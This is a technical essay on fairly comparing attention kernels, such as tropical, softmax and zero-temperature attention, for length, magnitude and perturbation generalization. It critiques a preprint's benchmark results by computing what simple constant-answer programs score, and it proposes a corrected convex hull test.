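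3. The score is minus the Hilbert metric, a distance that ignores constant shifts: $e_{ij}=-\big[\max_d(q_{id}-k_{jd})-\min_d(q_{id}-k_{jd})\big]$.
4. A maximum replaces the weighted average: $c_{id}=\max_j\,(e_{ij}+v_{jd})$.
5. The layer outputs $\exp(c_{id})$, followed by an ordinary linear map.

For example, take the query (2, 0) and two items with keys (3, 1) and (0, 2). The query minus the first key is (−1, −1), so the first item's score is 0. The query minus the second key is (2, −2), so the second item's score is −4. If the items' values are 1 and 4, the sums in step 4 are 1 and 0, and the output comes from the first item. But if the second value is 6, its sum is 2 and the output comes from the second item, even though its key is a worse match. In tropical attention, different entries of the output can also come from different items.

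Mohsenvand asked what is left of softmax at zero temperature. Let $Z_T=\sum_j e^{s_j/T}$ be the sum in the softmax denominator, with scores $s_j$ and temperature $T$. If $s^*$ is the highest score and $g^*$ is the number of items that reach it, then as $T$ falls to zero

$$T\ln Z_T\to s^*,\qquad Z_T\,e^{-s^*/T}\to g^*$$

For scores of 5, 5 and 3, the second expression is 2.14 at temperature 1 and 2.0003 at temperature 0.25. A plain maximum would return 5 without showing that two items share that score. The count matters when the answer includes the number of equally good candidates, such as the shortest routes between two towns.

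In Mohsenvand's network, each pair of items $(i,j)$ has its own stored vector, and the candidates are the third items $k$ that might link them. Two learned yes-or-no tests, $A$ and $B$, decide which candidates count:

$$N_\ell(i,j)=\sum_k A_\ell(i,k)\,B_\ell(k,j)$$

The network compares these counts in pairs and passes on only two bits per comparison, one for "larger" and one for "equal". A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so training computes the answer with the exact bits but adjusts the weights with the slope of a smooth curve.

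### What comes with tropical attention

Hashemi and colleagues write that their networks differ in architecture only in the attention kernel. But in their pseudocode, the tropical layer also has a logarithmic input map, three extra matrices, a learned offset and an exponential output map. Each of these could affect test results.

The logarithm and exponential change how the layer handles scale. If every input to the layer doubles and the linear maps have no bias terms, each logarithm rises by $\ln 2$. The Hilbert scores stay the same because constant shifts don't affect them. The values rise by $\ln 2$, so the output doubles after the exponential. Dot-product scores would quadruple. The stable Hilbert scores could help on a magnitude test even if the maximum contributes nothing, since a softmax average with the same scores, logarithm and exponential would respond to scaling in the same way.

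The offset acts as a position code. Subtracting the same number from every entry of a query or key leaves the Hilbert score unchanged, so $\lambda_j$ affects only the values. A large $\lambda_j$ makes the item at position $j$ less likely to supply the maximum. This could help in the several tasks that use sorted lists, where an item's position is its rank. However, training on lists of eight items does not train offsets for positions 9 to 64, and Hashemi and colleagues do not explain what the layer uses there.

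The extra max-plus matrices add capacity. At the width of 64 used in the paper's experiments, an ordinary attention layer has four 64 × 64 matrices, or 16,384 weights. Three max-plus matrices of the size given in the paper's formal definition add 12,288 weights, an increase of 75%. Unlike the pseudocode, that definition applies the logarithm directly to the item features and has no ordinary linear maps for queries, keys and values. Because the two differ, a replication should start from the released code.

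### A gap that came from the baseline

The baseline can also be at an unfair disadvantage. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined four studies in which short programs had generalized better than neural networks. The tasks were to control an agent, such as a racing car, and the networks learned from rewards instead of labelled answers.

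In the racing studies, the programs had completed laps on new tracks while all three networks had crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. The reward in these studies was

$$\beta V\cos\phi-|V\sin\phi|-V|l|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\phi$ its angle to the track and $l$ its distance from the centre line. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, which made speed less valuable. Of 30 new networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track, and of those, 76% completed one new track and 69% another. On the harder training track only 4 of 15 learned to finish a lap, but all four also completed both of its test tracks.

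A second set of tasks used small grids for training and 100 × 100 grids for testing. A network that received the whole grid had scored almost zero on the large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network that received only the neighbouring cells, as the programs did, plus its own last action. It scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks and 0.04 on the fifth. The gap remained in a parking task, where networks solved 86% of training situations and 18% of tighter ones.

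These results are about reinforcement learning, and the racing percentages leave out the many runs that never learned the training track. Still, changing the reward and inputs removed most of a gap that earlier work had attributed to the difference between programs and networks. A kernel comparison could likewise attribute a gain to the kernel when it came from other changes. If the new network receives logarithms, sorted inputs or a position offset, the softmax network should receive them too.

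### Matching everything else

A fair comparison needs controls on at least four parts of the set-up.

- **Position codes and normalization.** Every network should have the same codes and the same normalization layers in the same places. A layer that rescales features before attention can hide or create a difference in how kernels respond to large numbers.
- **Learning rate.** Maximums and softmax pass back different gradients, so the best rate may differ. Hashemi and colleagues used one training regime for all kernels, and their paper gives the learning rate as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another. The tester should instead try the same range of rates for each kernel, with the same number of runs, and choose by the intermediate shift described earlier. If the best rate for any kernel is at the end of the range, the range should grow for all of them.
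- **Initialization.** All shared weights should start from the same values, as in the paired runs described earlier. Extra max-plus matrices can start close to neutral, because a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and very low numbers elsewhere leaves a vector unchanged.
- **Depth and loops.** Mohsenvand first trained a network on depth-first search with 4 to 8 loops and tested it with 8. It scored 73.0% on 64-node graphs. Training with 8 to 32 loops and testing with 64 raised this to 86.8%, with no other change. If only the new kernel had received the extra loops, it would have gained 14 points that had nothing to do with the kernel.

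Comparisons should also control for network size, but matching the number of weights can conflict with matching the amount of computation. A direct implementation of the Hilbert metric stores a difference for every pair of items and every vector entry. With 1,024 items and vectors of length 64, that is 67 million numbers, or 268 MB per instance. A dot product needs no such table and runs on hardware built for matrix multiplication, so a softmax network with the same number of weights will usually train faster. It could use the time saved to train for more steps, or it could be made wider, though that would add weights. Extra loops add computation without adding weights.

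The tester can compare the kernels twice, once with the same number of weights and once with the same training time on the same hardware. A kernel that performs better only in the first comparison may still be useful, but the tester should report how much more computation it used.

Mohsenvand's tests on deeper graphs show why comparisons should control for network size. On shortest paths in 256-node graphs, his ordinary network found 77.3% of the correct pointers. Adding a second half that used zero-temperature comparisons raised this to 94.2%, but adding a second ordinary half raised it to 85.5%, so about half of the improvement could be due to size. For minimum spanning trees, the larger ordinary network did better than the one with zero-temperature comparisons, at 96.5% against 91.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

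### A factorial comparison

Tropical attention differs from softmax attention in its score function, its aggregation (the way it combines the values) and its input and output maps. Comparing the two complete layers cannot separate the effects of these differences, but a factorial design can, because it tests every combination. The four networks below all keep the logarithmic input map, the max-plus matrices and the exponential output, and all omit the position offset.

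| Score function | Softmax average, $c_{id}=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_{jd}$ | Maximum, $c_{id}=\max_j(e_{ij}+v_{jd})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Baseline for these maps | Differs from the baseline only in aggregation |
| Hilbert metric | Differs from the baseline only in the score | Tropical attention without the offset |

Suppose the networks in the top row score 30% and 65% on a length test and those in the bottom row score 35% and 70%. The maximum then adds 35 points with either score function, and the Hilbert metric adds only 5. If the scores are instead 30% and 32% in the top row and 31% and 70% in the bottom row, neither change does much alone and the benefit comes from combining them. A comparison of only the baseline and tropical attention would report the same 40-point gain in both cases. The size of the interaction is

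$$(\text{Hilbert, max}-\text{Hilbert, softmax})-(\text{dot, max}-\text{dot, softmax})$$

which is 0 in the first example and 37 points in the second.

The formulas predict that both networks with Hilbert scores should cope well with rescaled inputs, apart from the effect of biases and other layers, so success on that test would not be evidence that the maximum helps. The two networks with a maximum avoid dispersion, so both should do better on longer inputs if the maximum helps there.

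Two details could spoil the comparison. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a value need not affect a maximum, but it makes any average with positive weights minus infinity. Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm in all four networks prevents this. The two scores also differ in typical size, so each head needs a learned multiplier on its scores. Otherwise, one softmax might start out nearly uniform while the other puts nearly all its weight on one item.

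Averaging logarithms may put softmax at a disadvantage, since this is an unusual operation that becomes a geometric mean after the exponential. The tester should therefore repeat all four networks with ordinary linear maps, for eight in total, and compare the two sets to measure the effect of the maps. The tester could also try copying the value of the highest-scoring item, to separate the effect of hard selection from that of adding scores to values.

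Testing eight networks at five learning rates with three seeds each takes 120 runs, and training each network with ten final seeds adds 80. Hashemi and colleagues report training times of about 2.5 minutes per network for most tasks and 45 minutes for graph tasks. The 200 runs would therefore take about 150 hours for each graph task and 8 hours for each of the others on one GPU of the kind they used.

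### Reading the same weights at zero temperature

Mohsenvand's most informative kernel comparisons train a network once and then change only how it turns attention scores into weights. One uses the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of four attributes, such as colour, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The network receives one card and decides whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it. He trained six small attention layers on tables of 8 cards and tested them on tables of 364. Their accuracy averaged 72.0%, and three of the six were at chance. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised the average to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and setting the temperature to zero gave 99.8%. The layers had learned nearly correct scores, and dispersion caused most of the errors.

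In maximum retrieval, setting the temperature to zero was not enough on its own. The table gives accuracy on sets of 4,096 items for models trained on sets of 5 to 16.

| Network | Read as in training | Same weights at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention with learned scores | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Soft count of higher-priority rivals | 42.0% | at least 99.96% |

The softmax networks had learned scores that rose with priority but also depended slightly on an item's class, which should have no effect. A change of class shifted the score as much as a change in priority of 1.9 to 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. This hardly matters with 16 items, but with 4,096, about 8 to 25 other items have priorities that close to the top one, and a sharper kernel cannot correct the resulting errors. Mohsenvand predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy from these shifts alone and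 was within 0.5 points on average.

The counting networks avoid the problem by comparing priorities directly. For each item, they count the rivals with a higher priority, and the right item has a count of zero. The near-perfect network described earlier, whose only errors were on tied priorities, is a counting network. Mohsenvand trained it with exact counts from the start, and in each of ten training runs its accuracy stayed at 99.95% or higher, even with 16,384 items. The best published method he found scored 62.7% at 4,096 items.

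The bottom row of the table is strong evidence that a soft reading can hide a correct rule, because the weights are the same in both columns. The difference between the rows is weaker evidence about kernels, because the counting networks receive the result of every comparison between two priorities, which is most of what the task requires, while the softmax network has to learn an ordering from raw numbers. Mohsenvand's softmax networks also scored up to 18.5 points below the published results at some sizes, although even the published 22.6% at 4,096 items is far below the counting networks.

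### The CLRS-30 results and what they cost

Mohsenvand's CLRS-30 averages are higher than FloydNet's, but this compares whole systems. Both networks work on pairs of items, but they differ in how they combine the third items and in other ways, including their use of hints. Ten of FloydNet's thirty published scores come from runs with hints. Without hints, FloydNet averages 94.81% and Mohsenvand's system, with one network per task, averages 97.04%. Compared with FloydNet's published scores, Mohsenvand's are higher on 10 tasks, the same on 7 and lower on 13, so his higher average comes from larger margins on fewer tasks.

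This network is only partly zero-temperature. Half of its channels use exact counts, and the rest keep the strength of the best candidate as a real number, which the network carries from loop to loop. The 97.20% average for a single network on all thirty tasks also depends on changes outside the kernel. An earlier version averaged 96.87%. Mohsenvand then divided the task-scheduling deadlines by the input size, which raised the score on that task from 91.85% to 99.07%, and ran depth-first search for as many loops as there are nodes.

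The highest average, 97.98%, comes from using a fully zero-temperature network on tasks that depend only on comparisons and the partly zero-temperature one on the others. Mohsenvand made some of these choices after seeing results. With all the choices he first registered, the average is 94.77%, below FloydNet's published score. He also tested earlier designs on the official test inputs, so their results influenced the final design.

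One ablation in the study changes only the aggregation and keeps the width, loops, training steps and data the same. One of its tasks is to find strongly connected components, the groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. The hard cases are components that outside edges enter at five or more nodes. The network with exact counts got 65% of these entirely right, and a version with a soft sum got 69% in its single run. Training data had a much larger effect. The fully zero-temperature network got 56% of the hard cases right after standard training and 92% after Mohsenvand added graphs rich in such components.

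Training one network for one task took about an hour on a single mid-range GPU, and the reported runs cost about $1,300 to $1,400 in total. Longer inputs require much more computation. For $n$ items, the network stores $n^2$ vectors and does work proportional to $n^3$ in every loop, so going from 64 to 1,024 items multiplies the work per loop by 4,096. Depth-first search also needs about $n$ loops, so its total work is proportional to $n^4$. An ordinary attention layer does work proportional to $n^2$, so two networks with the same number of weights can require very different amounts of computation on long inputs, where their accuracy differs most.

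## One published three-way test examined closely

In their May 2025 preprint, Hashemi and colleagues tested the same networks on all three kinds of shift and reported the range of numbers for almost every task. A reader can therefore work out what the correct answers look like and what a program would score without solving the task. These calculations change the meaning of many results, including some of the best.

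### The experiment and its results

The preprint compares tropical attention, ordinary softmax attention, and the adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues. Every network had one layer, two heads and a width of 64, and trained on 100,000 instances with eight items each. The length test used 64 items, or 16 nodes for the two graph tasks. The magnitude and perturbation tests kept eight items. The magnitude test drew their numbers from a new range, and the perturbation test altered each number with probability 0.5, using a random whole number from a range set for each task.

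The two tasks besides the nine described earlier are fractional knapsack, in which items can be divided, and bin packing. In bin packing, the network predicts how many bins will be used if items are placed from largest to smallest, each in the first bin with room.

Each cell below gives the scores for softmax, adaptive and tropical attention, in that order. The first six tasks use mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last five use F1 in percent.

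| Task | Length | Perturbation | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | 13.48 / 4.19 / 0.25 | 13.28 / 2.83 / 0.28 | 34.45 / 5.35 / 5.80 |
| Bin packing | 136.50 / 129.82 / 95.36 | 0.24 / 10.20 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 24.81 / 0.20 |
| Shortest paths | 37.57 / 38.09 / 20.08 | 48.87 / 39.86 / 29.44 | 81.44 / 58.17 / 59.41 |
| Fractional knapsack | 125 / 118 / 117 | 9.12 / 8.56 / 5.58 | 394 / 309 / 168 |
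| 0/1 knapsack | 41 / 37 / 24 | 92 / 55 / 27 | 32 / 45 / 23 |
| Coin change | 0.84 / 0.42 / 0.19 | 1.36 / 0.98 / 0.67 | 1.06 / 0.67 / 0.21 |
| Convex hull | 45 / 49 / 95 | 92 / 93 / 98 | 21 / 21 / 34 |
| Quickselect | 3 / 17 / 68 | 18 / 22 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 44 |
| Connectivity | 40 / 52 / 71 | 22 / 31 / 25 | 82 / 65 / 85 |
| Subset sum | 18 / 30 / 80 | 2 / 3 / 85 | 30 / 38 / 72 |
| 3SUM | 81 / 80 / 82 | 60 / 62 / 66 | 28 / 30 / 25 |

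Tropical attention is best in 29 of the 33 comparisons. Adaptive attention beats it on the magnitude tests for balanced partition, shortest paths and 3SUM, and on the perturbation test for connectivity. In the total of 29, a narrow win on fractional knapsack, 117 against 118, counts the same as a 46-point lead on convex hull. Each table cell is a single number, with no spread across seeds. The tables also omit scores on ordinary eight-item instances, so they do not show how much any network's performance dropped when the inputs changed.

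The percentages are labelled micro-F1 in the caption and F1 in the appendix. Micro-F1 over both classes would equal accuracy, so a score of 0% on Quickselect would mean getting every item in every list wrong, which is very unlikely. The percentages are therefore probably F1 on the "yes" answers, at least for Quickselect.

The calculations below assume that the generator draws numbers independently and uniformly from the printed ranges, including both ends. The preprint says that the generator draws random whole numbers but does not give their distribution.

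### What simple programs score on longer inputs

| Task with 64 items | Simple program | Its score | Tropical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced partition | Always answer 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin change | Always answer 2 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Bin packing | Always answer 20 | about 50 | 95.36 |
| Subset sum | Always answer yes | nearly 100% | 80% |
| 3SUM | Always answer yes | about 87% | 82% |
| 3SUM | Answer yes if the target is between −60 and 60 | about 98% | 82% |
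| 0/1 knapsack | Always answer 68 | about 200 | 24 |
| Convex hull | Mark the leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom points | about 53% | 95% |

In balanced partition, the smallest difference between the two groups is even if the sum of the numbers is even, and odd if the sum is odd. With 64 numbers from 1 to 10, there are so many ways to split them that the answer is almost always 0 or 1, each half the time. A program that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.25. The tropical network has the same error to two decimal places, so it may have been giving a constant. The softmax networks' larger errors show that their outputs drifted away from the right range as the lists grew. That is a real difference between the kernels, but it doesn't show whether any of them can partition a list.

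Coin change has a similar problem. Among 64 coins worth 1 to 10, every denomination almost certainly appears, usually several times. A target of 10 then takes one coin, and any target from 11 to 20 takes two. A solver that always answers 2 is wrong only when the target is 10, which is one time in eleven, so its error is 0.09, lower than that of all three networks.

For bin packing, 64 items have an average total size of 352, and the bins hold between 10 and 30. The number of bins needed is therefore usually between 12 and 38, depending mostly on the capacity. Always answering 20 gives an error of about 50, though choosing that constant requires knowing the test answers. The networks did extrapolate to some extent, since one that kept giving answers suited to eight items would have an error above 300. But dividing the total size by the capacity and rounding up would do far better than any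 of the networks.

Almost every subset-sum instance in the length test has a solution, because 64 numbers from −5 to 5 can make any target from 1 to 10. The softmax networks' F1 scores of 18% and 30% mean they wrongly answered "no" most of the time. The tropical network answered "yes" much more often, but a program that always answers "yes" would have scored higher.

In 3SUM, the numbers run from −20 to 20, so any three add up to between −60 and 60. Targets run from −75 to 75, so only 121 of the 151 possible targets can be reached, and at most 80% of the answers can be "yes". With 64 numbers the share is slightly lower, about 77%, because the most extreme sums need several copies of 20 or −20. The three networks scored 80% to 82%, which is a few points better than always answering "yes" if these figures are accuracies, but about five points worse if they are F1 on the "yes" answers. In both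 cases, a program that reads only the target would score well above the networks. The share of "yes" answers also rises from roughly a quarter with eight numbers to about 77% with 64, so the test changes the answers' frequencies as well as the input length.

Hashemi and colleagues emphasize their Quickselect result most. They use a fixed $k$ but do not give its value, which affects how hard the task is. Lists of 64 numbers from 1 to 10 contain about six copies of each number, and the correct answer marks every copy of the k-th smallest. The k-th smallest number is 1 in 99% of lists if $k$ is 2, and in 89% if $k$ is 4. With $k$ this small, a network could do well by solving the easier problem of marking the smallest number in the list. This shortcut usually fails if $k$ is 7 or 8.

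The preprint also presents heat maps in which tropical attention stays sharp on lists of up to 1,024 numbers. A list of 1,024 has about 100 copies of 1, so the $k$-th smallest number is 1 for every $k$ up to 8, the largest $k$ that an eight-number training list allows. The Quickselect maps show only the eight items with the largest key vectors. The preprint reports no scores for lists longer than 64 items.

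### Where the length advantage holds up

On convex hull, tropical attention scored 95% against 45% and 49%. The expected number of hull corners among $n$ random points in a square has an exact formula:

$$E_n=\frac83\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1-2^{-k}}{k}-\frac{1}{n\,2^n}\right]$$

This gives 5.4 corners for 8 points and 10.8 for 64. The share of points on the hull falls from 67% to 17%, so a program that marks no points classifies 83% of them correctly in the length test, but its F1 is zero. Marking every point gives an F1 of only 29%. The points farthest left, right, up and down are always corners. Marking only these finds about 3.9 of the 10.8 corners, for an F1 of 53%, which is better than both softmax networks but far below 95%.

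The tropical network therefore did something on longer inputs that these programs cannot. The evidence would be stronger with several seeds and a clearer description of the points. The appendix says they are "sampled uniformly", which suggests real coordinates, but the caption of the settings table says the ranges supply whole numbers. If the coordinates are whole numbers, the 64 points lie on an 11 × 11 grid, where they would often coincide or lie in a line along the edge of the hull, and the calculation above would not apply.

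The 0/1 knapsack results also look informative. With 64 items, the best total averages about 68, roughly twice its value in training, and varies with both the capacity and the items. By a rough estimate, always answering 68 would give a squared error of about 200. The three networks had far lower squared errors of 41, 37 and 24, which correspond to typical errors of 6.4, 6.1 and 4.9. They extrapolated well, even with softmax. Tropical attention did modestly better, but with only one run per network, this advantage is unconfirmed.

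### New ranges that make new problems

For convex hull, the coordinates move from 0–10 to 11–21. This only shifts the distribution of points by 11 in each direction, and shifting all the points together doesn't change which ones are on the hull. Subtracting the average position from every point would make this an ordinary in-distribution test. The scores were only 21%, 21% and 34%. With eight points, marking every one as a hull point gives an F1 of 81%.

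This is a sound test with correct labels, and all three networks failed it. Tropical attention's failure is easy to explain, because its logarithm handles multiplication well but has no special way to handle addition. In Quickselect, the values move from 1–10 to 11–21, which is also nearly a pure shift. The tropical network scored 44% on that test and both softmax networks scored 0%, so the tropical kernel seems to help. However, replacing the numbers with their ranks would solve the problem completely.

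The shortest-path test moves edge lengths from 1–15 to 16–30. Any route with two or more edges is then at least 32 long, while a single edge is at most 30, so if every pair of nodes has an edge, copying the input gives every distance correctly. Even answering 23 for every pair of different nodes would give an error of about 19, compared with 58 to 81 for the networks.

The graphs may not be complete. In complete graphs with 16 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 15, nearly all shortest distances are at most 8, and always answering 4 would give a squared error well below 16. The networks' errors on the length test were 20 to 38, so either the networks did worse than a constant answer on this test too, or some edges are missing. Hashemi and colleagues replace the distance between unconnected nodes with "a large finite value", which could dominate the squared error if it occurs often. The preprint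 gives neither this value nor the probability that two nodes share an edge.

In coin change, the coin values move from 1–10 to 11–21. If the targets stay between 10 and 20, any two coins exceed the target, so a test meant to involve larger amounts of money only requires checking whether one coin equals the target. The answer is 1 if one does and 0 otherwise, because impossible targets are labelled 0. With eight coins, about 49% of the answers are 1, so always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. The tropical network's error of 0.21 is slightly better than that, while the softmax networks' errors are 1.06 and 0.67.

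However, according to the appendix, the out-of-distribution data also use wider ranges for the targets in coin change and subset sum, for bin capacities, and for the weights in 0/1 knapsack. The appendix doesn't give the new ranges. Bin capacities must have changed, since an item of size 100 does not fit in a bin that holds 30. If coin targets also grew, the argument above may fail. Wider ranges could also create a new problem. For example, if knapsack weights moved to 11–21 while the capacity stayed at 10–20, no bag could hold two items.

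In the subset sum test, the numbers go from a range of −5 to 5 to a range of −20 to 20, but the paper does not give the target range. If the targets also grew by a factor of four, the test would be close to a change of scale, where the formulas for tropical attention predict an advantage. Tropical attention scored 72%, against 30% and 38% for the other two models, but without the target range a reader cannot tell whether this confirms the prediction. For 3SUM, the appendix mentions wider numbers but no wider targets. With numbers from −375 to 375 and targets from −75 to 75, only about 6% of instances have a solution. Tropical attention came last on this test.

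For balanced partition, the new range is 11 to 100. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 5, according to a rough estimate that treats the 128 possible splits of eight numbers as independent. The adaptive and tropical networks had errors of 5.35 and 5.80.

### Training graphs without edges

The connectivity task has no numbers to enlarge, so its magnitude test raises the probability of an edge from 0.001 to 0.1. The lower value is the training setting, and it is very low for graphs with eight nodes. The generator draws directed edges and then ignores their direction. With 56 possible directed edges, the chance that a graph has none is

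$$0.999^{56}\approx 0.95$$

About 95% of the training graphs are therefore eight unconnected nodes. To learn that connections chain together, a network needs graphs where two edges meet at a node. Only about 70 of the 100,000 training graphs have such a pair.

The length test uses 16 nodes, apparently at the same edge probability, and about 79% of its graphs have no edges. If every node counts as connected to itself, a program that predicts only these self-connections has an F1 of about 98%, compared with 71% for the tropical network. If not, most test graphs contain no "yes" answers. A score of 71% does not show that the network can follow a path in either case.

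The magnitude test is more useful. At an edge probability of 0.1, an eight-node graph has about five edges, so its components vary. The tropical network scored 85% and ordinary softmax 82%. But the test mainly changes density and path length, so its name is misleading. It would also need a baseline that answers "yes" only for pairs joined directly by an edge.

### Perturbed inputs with the old answers

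The preprint calls its random changes sparse, although they alter half of the numbers on average. It says the altered values come from the usual input range, but the settings table gives 10 to 30 for subset sum, whose numbers normally lie between −5 and 5. The appendix does not say whether the random number replaces the old one or is added to it.

The old labels are a larger problem. According to the appendix, seven of the eleven tasks keep them: balanced partition, subset sum, both knapsack tasks, coin change, bin packing and connectivity.

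In balanced partition, after about half of the eight numbers are changed, whether their sum is odd or even is almost independent of the old sum. The new answer therefore differs from the old one by at least 1 in about half of the instances, so an exact solver scored against the old answers has a mean squared error of at least about 0.5. Always answering 0.5, regardless of the input, does better, because it is off by 0.5 on most instances and has an error slightly above 0.25. The tropical network's error is 0.28.

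The connectivity test is even worse. According to the preprint, each connection switches between present and absent with the perturbation probability, which is 0.5. The altered graph therefore contains each possible edge independently with probability 0.5, whether or not the edge was there originally, and carries no information about the original graph or its label. An exact solver would report that every node is connected in most altered graphs, while the labels would mark almost none as connected. The scores of 22%, 31% and 25% therefore cannot measure robustness.

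The subset-sum result looks like the best evidence for robustness, but it does not show whether the tropical network recognized solutions that survived the change or just strongly preferred to answer "yes". Tropical attention had an F1 of 85%, against 2% and 3% for the softmax networks. The softmax networks evidently answered "no" to nearly every altered instance, while the tropical network mostly kept answering "yes". About 82% of the original eight-number instances have a solution, so always answering "yes" to those would give an F1 of about 90%.

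For convex hull, the appendix does not specify whether the labels are for the original or the altered points. The F1 scores of 92%, 93% and 98% suggest the altered points, so the test may well be sound. If half of the coordinates had changed but the labels had not, a network could not recover the original hull of most instances, and such scores would be very hard to reach. This test also has the smallest gap between the kernels of any perturbation test scored by F1, apart from the two where an adaptive network was ahead or close behind.

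### What changed in the conference version

Hashemi and colleagues published a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract describes robustness to "perturbative noise" instead of adversarial attacks, and the new term is a better name for random changes. It also adds a comparison with recurrent attention networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

Several tasks are different too. In the description released with their code, Hashemi and colleagues treat balanced partition, 0/1 knapsack, bin packing and coin change as classification problems. Balanced partition now requires two groups with equal sums, and each coin can be used only once in coin change. The connectivity graphs have communities, or groups of densely connected nodes. Hashemi and colleagues' conference slides give the same list and add tests on text and images.

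According to a third-party summary of Hashemi and colleagues' conference paper, the revised scores show much the same pattern as the preprint's. On longer convex hull inputs, tropical attention scored 97.00%, compared with 42.75% for softmax, 48.25% for adaptive softmax and 53.83% for the recurrent network. This makes the hull result more credible. On balanced partition, tropical attention again scored highest, at 96.73%, and the lowest of the four scores was 80.55%. If the lists still had 64 numbers from 1 to 10, the answer would be "yes" almost exactly when the sum was even. A one-layer network would then have learned to tell odd sums from even ones, which would be surprising. More likely, the numbers had a different range or the generator made most instances solvable, in which case always answering "yes" might also score well.

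The table separates what follows from the preprint's own settings from what the revision settles.

| Point | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| A constant matches the balanced-partition score | Follows from the printed range | No longer applies, but the share of "yes" answers is open |
| Simple programs beat the networks on longer subset-sum and 3SUM inputs | Follows from the printed ranges if the scores are F1 | Open |
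| The magnitude test for convex hull is a pure shift | Certain | Open |
| Coin change has only the answers 0 and 1 on new values | True only if targets stay at 10–20 | Open |
| Most connectivity training graphs have no edges | Certain at the printed probability | Probably fixed by the community structure |
| Labels ignore the perturbation | Stated for seven tasks | Open |
| Random changes count as attacks | Certain | Fixed in the abstract |
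| Tropical attention leads on longer convex hull inputs | Supported by one score per kernel | Supported again, with another baseline |

The abstract, slides and code description do not include the new number ranges or specify when the labels are computed. The released generator contains the information needed to fill in every open row. A tester could use it to generate 1,000 instances of each test, run an exact solver on the altered inputs and count how often each answer occurs.

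### A corrected convex hull test

Convex hull is the best task to repeat because tropical attention shows its clearest advantage there and an exact algorithm can label thousands of points in a fraction of a second. The specification below keeps the original training length.

1. **Instances.** Draw eight points with real coordinates from 0 to 10 and mark the corners of their hull. For half of the training set, put four of the points at roughly even spacing on a random ellipse and the other four inside the shape that they form. Discard any instance in which moving one point by 0.001 could change a label.
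2. **Length.** Test 1,000 new instances at each of 8, 32, 64 and 128 points, and keep 16 points for choosing the learning rate. In the square, the share of corners falls from 67% at 8 points to 28%, 17% and 10%. In the ellipse instances, make half of the points corners at every size, so that a drop in accuracy there cannot come from a change in the label share.
3. **Magnitude.** Take the same eight-point instances and shift them by 11, multiply them by 2 and by 10, and rotate them by 30 degrees around their centre. Report each change separately. Every label stays the same.
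4. **Perturbation.** Move one interior point to 100 random places inside the hull, and count the instance as solved only if the network is right every time. Then move that point just outside one edge and recompute the labels. The network now has to mark it as a corner. Skip instances without an interior point.
5. **Solver check.** Store all coordinates at the precision the network receives, and run the exact algorithm on those stored values. It must score 100% on every test set.
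6. **Baselines.** Include programs that mark no point, every point and the four extreme points. Also train a softmax network on coordinates with the average position subtracted and the spread divided out.
7. **Runs.** Give each kernel the same input and output maps and the same range of learning rates, then train ten networks per kernel with matching seeds. For every test, report F1 on the corners, the share of instances with no errors and the spread across seeds.

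The most informative comparison is with the softmax network that uses centred coordinates. This network should not lose accuracy on the shift and scaling tests, but its attention can still spread over more items when inputs have 64 points. If the tropical network still scores at least 40 points higher on both the square and the ellipse instances, its advantage on longer inputs is real and does not depend on how often the answer is "yes".
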